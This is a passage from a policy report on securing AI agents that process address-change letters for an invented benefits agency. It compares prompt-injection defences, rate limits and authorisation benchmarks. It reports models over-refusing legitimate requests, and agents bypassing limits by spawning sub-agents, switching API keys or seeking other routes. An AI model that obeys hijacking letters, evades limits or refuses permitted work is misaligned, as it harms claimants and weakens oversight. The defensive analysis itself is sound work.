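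An attacker who can try many times may have a good chance of success even when a single attempt rarely works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks, in which attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Later models may do better. But sending a hundred letters costs an attacker little, so the agency should ask its supplier for the success rate after many attempts as well as after one.

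Narisetty and colleagues also describe another team's attacks on twelve published defences, carried out with full knowledge of how each one worked. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but the team got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The defences included prompt instructions, filters and special training, all of which rely on a model to distinguish instructions from data.

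### A policy check on every call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes that decision away from the model. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each naming an operation and the values it may contain. Fixed software checks every call against the list and refuses any call that no rule allows. For case 8841, the list could allow "read contact details" and "change address" for one claimant. An export matches no rule, so the software refuses it and returns an error message, and the agent can continue with the address change.

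An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs another operation. Progent therefore uses a model to write the first list of permitted calls from the user's request and to propose changes as results come in. A hostile letter could fool this model too, so a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, compares each proposed list with the current one. Progent applies a change automatically only if the new list permits nothing that the current one doesn't. Any other change needs approval, as 6% of changes did on AgentDojo.

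Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Progent's creators hadn't tried, and measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also tried an adaptive attack, one written specifically to get past Progent. It did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one template. Ma and colleagues used an automated search to find attacks, which got past Progent in 0.5 to 7.7% of AgentDojo cases, depending on the model. *guardscope* (2026) overlooks this work and counts Narisetty and colleagues' test as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor.

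Agents complete far fewer open-ended tasks when Progent is in place. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with looser tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without Progent and 6.7% with it. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a similar drop for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, from 65.0% to 10.0%, while 15.3% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. Address changes are far more predictable than these tasks, so the agency should see a smaller drop. But a letter that reports a move, a new partner and a missing payment is closer to AgentDyn's tasks.

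*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose et al., 2026) changes the set of available tools at every step. Before launch, AgenTRIM runs the agent in a controlled setting to find out which tools the agent actually has, and labels each one as high or low risk. Later, when a step needs a high-risk tool, the agent gets only that tool, and a second model must approve the call based on a short summary of progress. The success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, probably because the summaries kept the agent from repeating itself. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

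AgenTRIM's default labels would be dangerous in a benefits agency because they class any tool that changes nothing as low risk. A tool that exports a list would therefore stay available whenever the agent was only looking things up. Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM used this gap by asking the agent only to open a web page. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading can be high risk where records are confidential. An organisation can set its own labels, and could use the grades in the earlier table of operations.

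Checks on tool calls block some actions that the model would otherwise take. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes an application for medical reports in which each agent had its own list of permitted tools. In 6 of 43 trials, the model tried to call a tool that was not on the agent's list, and the software blocked the call.

Defences differ widely in how much they reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. The check in *NOMOS*, built from written rules, stopped all the attacks that reached it and lowered task completion by 8.3 percentage points. A simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo, which removes tools that seem irrelevant to the task, let 11.8% of attacks through and lowered completion by more than twice as much. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a check in front of imitations of Jira and ServiceNow,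 which offices use to track requests. The data owner limits what any agent may receive, and an agent's own policy can only tighten that limit. The share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%.

If the invented agency lost the same 18.2 points, caseworkers would get another 218 letters a day, or about 36 hours of work at ten minutes each. The agency's actual loss could be much smaller, because every address change needs the same few calls. It should measure that loss before promising any savings.

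### Keeping the letter away from the model that acts

A policy check limits what a misled model can do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also prevents outside text from misleading the model that plans the work. A planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A reading model sees the untrusted text but can't call any tools, and it can only supply values that the program asks for. For case 8841, the program might look like this:

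```
letter   = open_letter(case 8841)
address  = reading_model(letter, "new address")
claimant = claimant_for(case 8841)
change_address(claimant, address)
```

The program has no line that exports a list, and the reading model can't add one, whatever the letter contains. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks this against a policy before each call. For example, a policy could require that the claimant's identity come from the agency's case file, not the letter.

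According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent.

ROPE also checks where values come from, but without the separate program. It refuses a call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, comes from untrusted text rather than the user. Ma and colleagues tested it alongside the other defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attacks. Four of these researchers also helped create ROPE, so they have an interest in its score.

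| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: standard attack succeeds | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack succeeds | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attack succeeds | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 2.1% | 80.7% |
| PIGuard filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
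| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

With the older model, only Progent, ROPE and CaMeL kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 10%. CaMeL reduced it to zero, but the agent lost most of its usefulness. With the newer model, a one-sentence reminder did almost as well as CaMeL (2.1% compared with 1.8%). That difference is one attack out of 389, and each figure comes from a single run.

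This result does not show that the reminder is as safe as CaMeL. Six rounds is a small effort, and more rounds help an attacker. Against PIGuard on the older model, the attack success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve, and there is no reason to expect a reminder to stop that rise. With CaMeL, an attacker cannot add an export by rewording the letter, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened it.

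Much of the usefulness agents lose under these designs comes from how people write the rules. Microsoft's Fides, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data by trust and confidentiality and uses the labels to decide which actions are safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares Fides's policy with a more specific one that has separate rules for individual actions and values. The same agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under Fides's policy and 62.5% under the specific one. CaMeL also needs rules written for each setting, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests. AgentDyn's creators had found that it completed no tasks there.

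Who chooses the rules also matters. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), researchers fixed each agent's policy before it read any hostile text. No adaptive attack succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct policy, but when a model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, though in none of the other three settings. This supports having officials write the permission forms for address changes in advance.

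### A design for the address letters

The agency can get most of CaMeL's protection without a planning model by using the arrangement described earlier, in which a model with no tools reads the letter and a fixed program does the rest. The program should check each value before using it. A claim number has a fixed format, but an address is free text, and an attacker could put a sentence in that field to mislead another model later, such as one that drafts the reply. Checking the address against a national address list would catch this.

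If a letter contains more than one kind of request, the reading model can pick more than one of the officials' prewritten permission forms, and the agency can open a separate case for each form.

The wording of the agent's task also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user left to outside text. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had given every detail, 31.1% where the agent had to find a detail in a document, and 54.2% where the user had told it to do whatever a document asked. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, but the order was the same with no defence. An agency can write standing instructions such as "Record the new address in this letter", which leaves only the address to the letter, instead of "Deal with this letter", which leaves everything to it. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent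 and ROPE kept attack success to about 10% or less however much the user left open.

### A false address that passes every check

Suppose the altered tenancy agreement contains a false address for the claimant's new home instead of an export instruction. The reading model copies that address rather than the one in her letter, and the policy check approves the call because the permission allows either address.

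Tracking where values came from doesn't solve this. ROPE and CaMeL suit a user who states her request and then has an agent work with documents she doesn't trust. A rule can then block an account number that came from a document. At the agency, the new address always comes from the claimant's post. A rule against using values from the post would block all 1,200 changes a day, and an exception for addresses would let the false one through. The agency can reduce the risk by taking the address only from the claimant's own letter or form. If an attachment gives a different address, a caseworker should check the case. This stops the altered tenancy agreement, but not a forged letter.

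Wrong labels create a similar gap. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems generally treat the user's words as trustworthy. If Dana copies a paragraph from a letter into her request, the software treats it as coming from her. They also report that Fides, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The agency should require that unlabeled data be treated as untrusted.

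Refusals can also reveal information. *guardscope* lists an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information from the pattern of what a system denies. If an agent that normally opens anyone's contact details tells a caller that it can't open one woman's, the caller may guess that she is under protection. The agency can avoid this by giving outsiders the same reply whether a record is blocked or no record matches.

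That leaves the notices sent to claimants' old addresses as the main safeguard. The agency should count how many people reply that they haven't moved. None of the benchmarks measures this, and it would show how many false changes are passing every check.

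## Limiting how fast and how much an agent can do

Some leaks and false changes will get past every check, so the agency also needs to limit how many can happen before somebody notices. Activity limits are already used to keep a service running when one caller sends too many requests, and to slow down anyone who misuses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them for interrupting long-running tasks and disrupting malicious workflows. In one of their scenarios, a small flaw, rather than an attacker, makes several agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the extra calls strain the system.

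### The token-bucket calculation

A common way to limit calls is the token bucket. Each call uses up one token. These tokens are unrelated to the credentials that show what a sender may do. The bucket gains *r* tokens a minute and holds at most *b*, with any excess discarded. When the bucket is empty, the system can delay the next call, refuse it, or let it through and flag it for later attention.

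The bucket starts with at most *b* allowances and gains at most *rT* over *T* minutes. It can't go below zero, so the number of calls in that time can't exceed *b + rT*. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives a fuller proof.

Suppose the invented agency still lets its agent search for claimants, and puts a bucket on "find a person". The day's 1,200 letters need 2.5 searches a minute, so the agency sets *r* at 3 to leave some room, and *b* at 10 so that the agent can catch up after a pause. A hostile letter then hijacks the agent, and staff take four hours to notice:

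```
10 + (3 × 240) = 730 searches
730 × 50 matches = 36,500 records
```

That is the worst case, in which every search returns 50 new people. The agency can reduce it in several ways.

| Change to the example | Searches before detection | Records exposed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 36,500 |
| Refill rate cut to 2.5 a minute | 610 | 30,500 |
| Detection in 30 minutes | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 matches per search | 730 | 3,650 |
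| Cap of 2,000 different people a day | 40 or more | 2,000 |
| 5 matches and detection in 30 minutes | 100 | 500 |

Slowing the agent helps least, because the agency can't set the refill rate below the pace of legitimate work. Returning fewer matches per search doesn't slow the agent, but a search for a common name would also need a date of birth. The cap on how many people the agent can see works no matter how long detection takes that day, but it can also stop legitimate work. If the average search showed the agent two new people, the agent would reach the cap after 1,000 letters.

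A hijacking may go unnoticed for more than four hours. If it starts when the office closes at five and nobody looks until nine the next morning, the same bucket allows 2,890 searches, which could expose up to 144,500 records. An agent that works only in office hours doesn't need an allowance at night, so the agency can stop the refill and empty the bucket at closing time.

### What each kind of cap bounds

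Under a limit on API calls, a search for one person counts the same as an export of the whole caseload, so the agency also needs to count things other than calls.

| What the agency counts | Example of a limit | Harm it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 searches a minute | Overload and runaway loops | One export can copy 2 million records |
| People | 2,000 different claimants a day | Bulk disclosure | A violent former partner needs only one address |
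| Fields | Current address only | How much a leak reveals about each person | A list of addresses is dangerous by itself |
| Money | $5,000 a day in altered payments | Theft and lost income | Leaks, which move no money |
| Changes that are hard to undo | 200 address changes until a person checks a sample | Repeated errors | Rare errors that the sample doesn't contain |

The last row deals with a problem that narrow permissions couldn't solve. An agent that leaves out flat numbers while working at its normal pace can corrupt 600 records in four hours without reaching any speed limit. If it has to stop after 200 changes until a caseworker has compared 20 of them with the letters, the error affects at most 200 people, provided the caseworker spots it. Staff can easily reverse an address change in the database, but they can't undo the delivery of mail to the wrong address.

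Ready-made tools mostly count requests. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard way for servers to report how much of a caller's quota is left. It defines three units: requests, bytes of content and requests running at the same time. A limit on bytes would catch a large export, but none of the three units counts people or money. The agency has to build those counts into the record system, because only that system can link a call to the person whose record it opens or the payment it changes. The draft does not treat its quota messages as access control. A caller can ignore them, so the server still has to refuse calls over the limit.

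### Why sub-agents defeat a limit on each token

If each access token has its own bucket, *N* callers with a token each can make *N* times as many calls as one. If an agent starts five sub-agents with a token each, together they can make 3,650 searches in four hours and expose up to 182,500 records, even though every sub-agent stays within its limit.

Five sub-agents is a realistic number. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting work, found that Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12 to 13% of theirs. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the model's preference, because it didn't improve results. An agency that switches models could therefore multiply its exposure without changing any limits.

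Short-lived tokens, which are otherwise safer, make this problem worse. If each case gets a new token with a full bucket of ten searches, the agent can run at least 6,000 searches across the 600 cases it handles in four hours.

The record system can fix this by counting every call against whoever started the delegation chain, which it can read from the token. Sub-agents and new tokens then draw on the same bucket. HM Land Registry's *REST Rate Limiting* describes a similar arrangement for the property register for England and Wales, in which each login has a limit and all users in a business unit share another. The benefits agency could give each caseworker a bucket and the whole agent a larger one, and require every call to pass both. A runaway task that Dana started would then use up her allowance before it held up her colleagues.

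A shared quota can still fail if two sub-agents check it at the same moment, because both see one allowance left and both go ahead. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this with sub-agents that shared a spending limit. They overspent in all 30 runs when the counter had no lock, and in none when a lock made each sub-agent wait its turn. Khan also collected 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets. These come from public bug reports, so they can't show how common such failures are, but 11 entries in the wider catalogue involve this race between sub-agents.

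When sub-agents run on separate systems, a single shared counter may be slow or unreachable, so the parent can give each of them part of its allowance. The parent must deduct what it gives away from its own allowance, or the total would grow. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with scope, since two sub-agents can hold the same narrow scope but only one of them can use the last of an allowance.

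Several designs limit what an agent can do through sub-agents. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, subtracts each sub-agent's share from its parent's allowance. An early version accepted negative shares, which let a parent increase its own allowance. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, also charges everything a sub-agent spends to its parent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings for a whole session, including one on irreversible effects, and counts a parent's past use against each new sub-agent. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent. The proof compares a parent with only one sub-agent, so an agency would still have to check what several sub-agents can do side by side.

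Lost replies can also let agents exceed a limit. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a user allows two payments, and two sub-agents get one each. The second sub-agent pays. The first sends its payment too, but the reply never arrives, so the software assumes that the payment failed and returns the allowance. The second sub-agent uses it, and then the first payment goes through after all, so three payments have gone through under a limit of two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping an allowance reserved until the system that makes the payment confirms what happened. Some allowances may then stay locked permanently, which is reasonable where a payment can't be recalled.

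### What governments' published limits are for

Limits on real government APIs are far looser than the invented agency's. The UK tax authority allows each application three requests a second, according to HMRC's *Reference guide*. The *Developer Manual* for api.data.gov, a shared gateway to US federal APIs, gives a default limit of 1,000 requests an hour. Companies House's *Rate limiting* gives a limit of 600 requests per five minutes for the UK's company register. BCDA's *429 Client Error* (2024) gives 300 per five minutes for a US API that supplies Medicare claims in bulk.

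| API | Who shares one limit | Calls possible in four hours | What the limit is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tax (HMRC) | One application | 43,200 | Preventing excessive use and attacks that overload the service |
| UK company register (Companies House) | One application | 28,800 | Keeping up service quality and protecting callers from their own loops |
| Medicare bulk claims (BCDA) | One internet address | 14,400 | Reliability for all users |
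| US federal gateway (api.data.gov) | One API key | 4,000 | Keeping excess traffic off agencies' servers |
| Invented agency's searches | One delegation chain | 730 | Bounding a leak before anyone notices |

If the invented agency adopted HMRC's limit, a hijacked agent could make enough searches in four hours to copy the records of all 2 million claimants. HMRC bases its limits on expected loads and peaks, so an official who hears that an API "has rate limiting" should ask what the limit was meant to prevent.

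The method of counting also affects how many requests a caller can make in a short time. The Companies House allowance returns in full at the end of each five-minute window, so a caller could make 600 requests just before the reset and 600 just after. The api.data.gov count rolls forward continuously, so a caller who makes 500 requests at 10:15 and 500 at 10:25 has to wait until 11:15 for the first 500 to become available again.

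Blue Button, the Medicare API through which members share their claims, doesn't publish its rate limit. CMS says that Blue Button shares data with three bulk-download APIs and that their needs determine the limit, so the limit is higher than an app for individual members requires. CMS's *API Terms of Service* (2022) lists the aims of limiting as managing load, promoting equitable access and preventing abuse. Because each member has to approve an app before it can read her claims, a high limit is less dangerous here than at the benefits agency, whose agent can search for people who have never heard of it.

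### What throttling costs

Tight limits cause delays when work arrives unevenly. Suppose letters double to 2,400 a day in September, when many tenancies start. With the bucket described above, the agent can make 1,450 searches in an eight-hour day, so 950 letters wait, and the backlog reaches 4,750 after five days. Doubling the refill rate would clear the letters but raise the possible leak from 36,500 records to 72,500. If the agency had already cut each response to five matches, it could double the rate when claimants need it and expose at most 7,250 records.

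Real services also adjust their limits for peaks. In February 2018, CMS expected a rush of reports from clinicians before a deadline. The Developer Group for QPP APIs (2018), in *Announcement*, set a limit of 25 requests a second, averaged over two minutes, with bursts of up to 40 a second over five seconds. It advised developers to stay below 15 a second because the system had known performance problems.

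Request limits set per application can lock out citizens who have done nothing unusual. HMRC's *Development practices* tells software suppliers to register one application for all their customers. Those customers then share a limit of three requests a second unless HMRC agrees to more. If the benefits agency copied this rule, an assistant that needed three calls per address change could serve one claimant a second. If 100,000 of its users reported a move on the same day, the last would wait nearly 28 hours. Limits set per internet address can also lock out people who share a connection in a library or advice centre.

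Limits can also block an assistive tool whose calls resemble an attack. A blind claimant's assistant might read her whole record in advance so that it can answer her questions aloud, and its burst of calls would look like someone copying data. Polli and colleagues include a standard message for telling a caller that its requests look abnormal, but the message doesn't help a claimant who never sees it. Limiting the number of people whose records an agent can open works better here than limiting calls, because the assistant opens only one record, with its user's approval. Anyone the agency blocks needs another way to reach it, such as a phone line.

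Agents often respond badly to limits. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models in 24 situations where a tool had refused a call because of a rate limit. When the error message was "Wait before retrying", the models recovered in only 6% of trials on average. In most of the rest they stopped, perhaps because a model cannot wait unless its software restarts it. When the message specified a wait of a few seconds and named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. At the benefits agency, the first message could leave a letter unprocessed without anyone knowing. Australian Government guidance suggests monitoring errors from failed calls, including through alerts and logs, and providing a fallback.

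An agent may instead keep retrying. Khan notes that a loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices. BCDA recommends exponential backoff, in which the caller waits longer after each refusal, for example one second, then two, then four. The agency's application should enforce these waits and stop after a few attempts, because the model can't be relied on to do either.

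A blocked agent may also look for another route, as one did at a Medicare portal (covered in a later section). Developers sometimes build in this behavior. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that waits out a model supplier's short limits but switches to the next account when one runs out of its allowance. An assistant that did the same with government API keys would get around any limit on a single key. Companies House may ban applications that try to bypass its limits, and CMS may block them, but a ban also cuts off the people who depend on the application.

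The refusal should therefore make clear whether the agent may try again. The clinicians' API returned error 403 when a caller went over its limit, while HMRC uses 403 for missing permission and 429 for too many requests. An agent that receives the wrong code might wait for access it will never get, or treat a temporary limit as a reason to try a different operation. For a temporary limit, the benefits agency can return 429 with the waiting time and the call to repeat. Once the day's quota is used up, the application should end the task and send the letter to a caseworker.

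## When the agent should refuse or ask a person

A used-up quota is the simplest reason for the agent to hand a letter to a caseworker, because ordinary software can count how many requests the agent has handled. Most other reasons depend on what the sender wants. One claimant may report a move, another may ask for her ex-partner's address, and someone signing as a police officer may ask where a third person lives. Before launch, the agency has to decide which requests the agent completes, which it passes to a person and which it refuses.

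When the agent asks a person, the task stays open until a named official with authority over it decides. A refusal ends the task because nobody can approve it through this channel. The agent's reply should then tell the sender about any other route.

### Eight requests

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant who has signed in asks which address the agency holds for her | Do | The data is hers, and she has proved who she is |
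| A letter reports a claimant's new address, the details match, and the record carries no warning | Do | The agency collected addresses for this purpose, and the payment stays the same |
| The same letter comes from someone whose rent support depends on the area | Ask | The move could change what she receives |
| A letter reports a new address and a new bank account | Ask | A thief would ask for the same two things |
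| A claimant asks for her ex-partner's address so that she can send him court papers | Refuse | He gave it to the agency to claim benefits, and she could be a danger to him |
| An email from a police officer asks where a claimant lives | Ask | Disclosure may be lawful, but an official has to confirm the sender and the legal basis |
| A manager asks for a list of all claimants of one nationality | Refuse | The agent's task never needs it, and it could serve unlawful discrimination |
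| A caseworker tells the agent to suspend a payment because post came back undelivered | Ask | Stopping someone's income is a legal decision for an authorised official |

The agent should ask a person about the police email because the request may be genuine and urgent, for instance when someone is missing. It shouldn't reply itself, since anyone can set up a convincing email address. An official trained in disclosure can ring the force on its published number, ask for the legal basis and send only what that basis covers.

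When a letter asks for both a new address and a new account, the agent should hold both changes. If it changed the address first, a thief who had sent the request would receive the agency's letter asking the claimant to confirm the new account.

Ordinary software can enforce most of the rules in this table by checking the agency's records and the agent's permissions. The model only has to classify each request, and if no row fits, the agent should ask a person.

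### Purpose and disclosure

Under data protection law, how an organisation may use data depends first on why it collected the data. The agency collected addresses to pay people and write to them, so it may use one to redirect a claimant's post but not to help her ex-partner find her. The general rules differ more on police requests and on decisions that software makes alone.

| Law | Using data for a new purpose | Police requests | Decisions by software alone, late 2026 |
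|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The new purpose must be compatible with the old one, or rest on consent or a specific law | Disclosure needs a basis in EU or national law | Banned if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions |
| UK | Much the same as in the EU | The law permits disclosure to prevent or detect crime, but a request alone doesn't compel it | Allowed with safeguards, and with tighter limits for health and other sensitive data |
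| US (federal agencies) | Without consent, disclosure must fit an exception, such as a published "routine use" compatible with the original purpose | The head of the requesting body must ask in writing, naming the records and the investigation | No general ban |
| Australia | The purpose must be related and expected, or rest on consent or a law | Permitted where reasonably necessary for law enforcement, with a written note | No general ban, but a duty of disclosure starts on 10 December |

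Laws written for benefits records are often stricter. In Britain, for example, benefits staff can commit an offence by disclosing a claimant's information without lawful authority. An agent can't commit that offence, but the person who set it up to answer police emails might have to justify that decision.

Legal protection against the request for a list by nationality can vary widely. UK and EU law doesn't give nationality itself special protection, but it does protect data revealing ethnic origin, which nationality can do. The US Privacy Act of 1974 covers only citizens and permanent residents, so many of the people on such a list would have no rights under it. The agency therefore shouldn't rely on the local privacy statute to decide whether the agent refuses this request.

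### Limits on automated decisions

EU law generally bans exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as explicit consent, as AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) explains. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the European Commission wants to move away from that ban. Member states seem less keen. An early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, the date of its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing ban still applies.

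A decision may still count as automated even if a caseworker signs it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A benefits agency whose staff always follow the agent's recommendation could face the same argument.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that a compromise text moved the duties for this group to 2 December 2027. The Council gave the changes final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

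The UK has replaced its ban on solely automated decisions with a more permissive rule, in force since 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the agency must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision also draws on sensitive data such as health records, as one about disability benefits might, the agency needs the person's explicit consent, or a contract or law that meets a public-interest test.

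An ordinary address change probably falls outside these rules. Software that applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making its own decision, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator. Approving or refusing a benefit clearly is a decision, and changing rent support comes close. The ICO adds that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can accurately identify the people a decision significantly affects. The agency's rule for spotting area-dependent rent support therefore matters legally, and an outdated list could put all 1,200 changes in doubt.

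The British rules are not yet final, so an agency that launches an agent now has to work from a draft. The regulator, the ICO, listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It also asked for evidence about agents by 20 November to inform a statutory code, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

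No general American statute gives people a right to a human decision, but benefits claimants have some protection. The Supreme Court held in 1970 that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before an agency stops their payments. Before a federal agency cuts a benefit because two databases disagree, it must also verify the information independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. This requirement covers many cases in which an agent finds a mismatch and proposes a suspension. State agencies, which run many of the benefits, must also follow state law.

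From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. The law firm Macpherson Kelley explains that the duty also covers software whose work is "substantially and directly related" to a decision, and that the Act's examples include granting or refusing statutory benefits. An agent that only prepares a file for a caseworker could therefore be covered.

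A disclosure duty doesn't stop bad decisions, such as those made under Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful and, in July 2023, recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September, would create such a framework. It is a private member's bill, so it doesn't automatically have the government's backing. The government plans its own framework for federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

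### SudoBench: can a model tell who may ask?

All these rules assume that someone can tell an authorised request from an unauthorised one. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. Within a pair, the user's words, the document and the action are identical, and only one fact about authority changes. The model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. It passes only if it gets both right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

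In one pair of cases, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete the tasks in it. The memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if the software has verified that another colleague wrote the memo, but not if the author is an outsider whom the software couldn't verify.

The pairs form three groups of 45. In the first, the user's permissions change, as when a caseworker with access to a record and one without it make the same request. In the second, the document's author changes, as with the memo. In the third, a verified colleague uses a document to request something that the current permissions may or may not allow, which tests whether the model treats an action as authorised because a trusted author requested it.

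Siu and colleagues tested ten leading models from spring 2026 under four conditions: no information about authority, a label showing who wrote each text and whether the software had verified the writer, a list of permitted operations, and both the label and the list. They then calculated what would happen if software also blocked every unauthorised action.

| What the model had | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not completed | Pairs with both halves right |
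|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 59.9% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 45.6% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| List of permissions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Both | 14.4% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| Both, with software blocking unauthorised actions | 0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

In the first row, the two halves of each pair look the same to the model, so the row isn't a fair test of judgement. It is still a realistic test, because none of the four related open-source systems for running agents that Siu and colleagues audited gave the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions.

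Labels and lists reduced wrongful actions by about three quarters but barely changed how often models failed to do legitimate work. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data", for example), even though the user was entitled to it. Another 12% were refusals that cited a missing authorisation when nothing in the model's instructions implied one was missing. With both kinds of information, 15% of failures came from runs that hit a five-turn limit, so the 37% failure rate overstates how often models deliberately refuse.

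The models varied widely around these averages. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98 to 100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance, but got only 64.4% of pairs right. An agency that changed supplier without changing its own rules could go from an agent that sends too much to caseworkers to one that sends too little.

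Suppliers have since released newer models, which may do better. The same pattern appeared in a second set of 45 pairs with a hospital setting, so it doesn't come only from the consulting firm's files. Forged labels inside documents misled the models in 25 of 300 runs. Those forgeries were simple, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

In the benchmark, an unverified author is a reason to refuse. The benefits agency can't use that rule, because every letter it receives comes from an unverified author. It has to rely on whether the letter matches the claimant's record, which ordinary software already checks.

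A model's judgement is therefore useful as an extra safeguard. If the model flags a letter as possibly forged, the agency should stop the task and have a person check the letter. But the model going ahead with a request is poor evidence that the request is authorised, so software outside the model has to check authorisation. No software can make a model complete a task it wrongly refuses, however. If the agent failed on 37.1% of the agency's letters, caseworkers would have 445 extra letters a day, or about 74 hours of work at ten minutes each. Address changes are simpler than most of the benchmark's tasks, so the actual failure rate should be much lower, but the agency has to measure it.

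### Should a model refuse an official order?

The head of the agency might order a list of claimants by nationality to pass to a ministry that plans to harass the claimants. A clerk might refuse, leak the order or work slowly. If an agent has replaced the clerk, it matters whether the agent would produce the list.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, argues that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that replacing them with AI could remove a check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic itself asks. The constitution's tests of legitimacy include whether the power comes from a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account, and whether those involved act openly. An order that cites a statute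 and goes through the agency's lawyers would look better on these tests than one that comes with a request not to log it.

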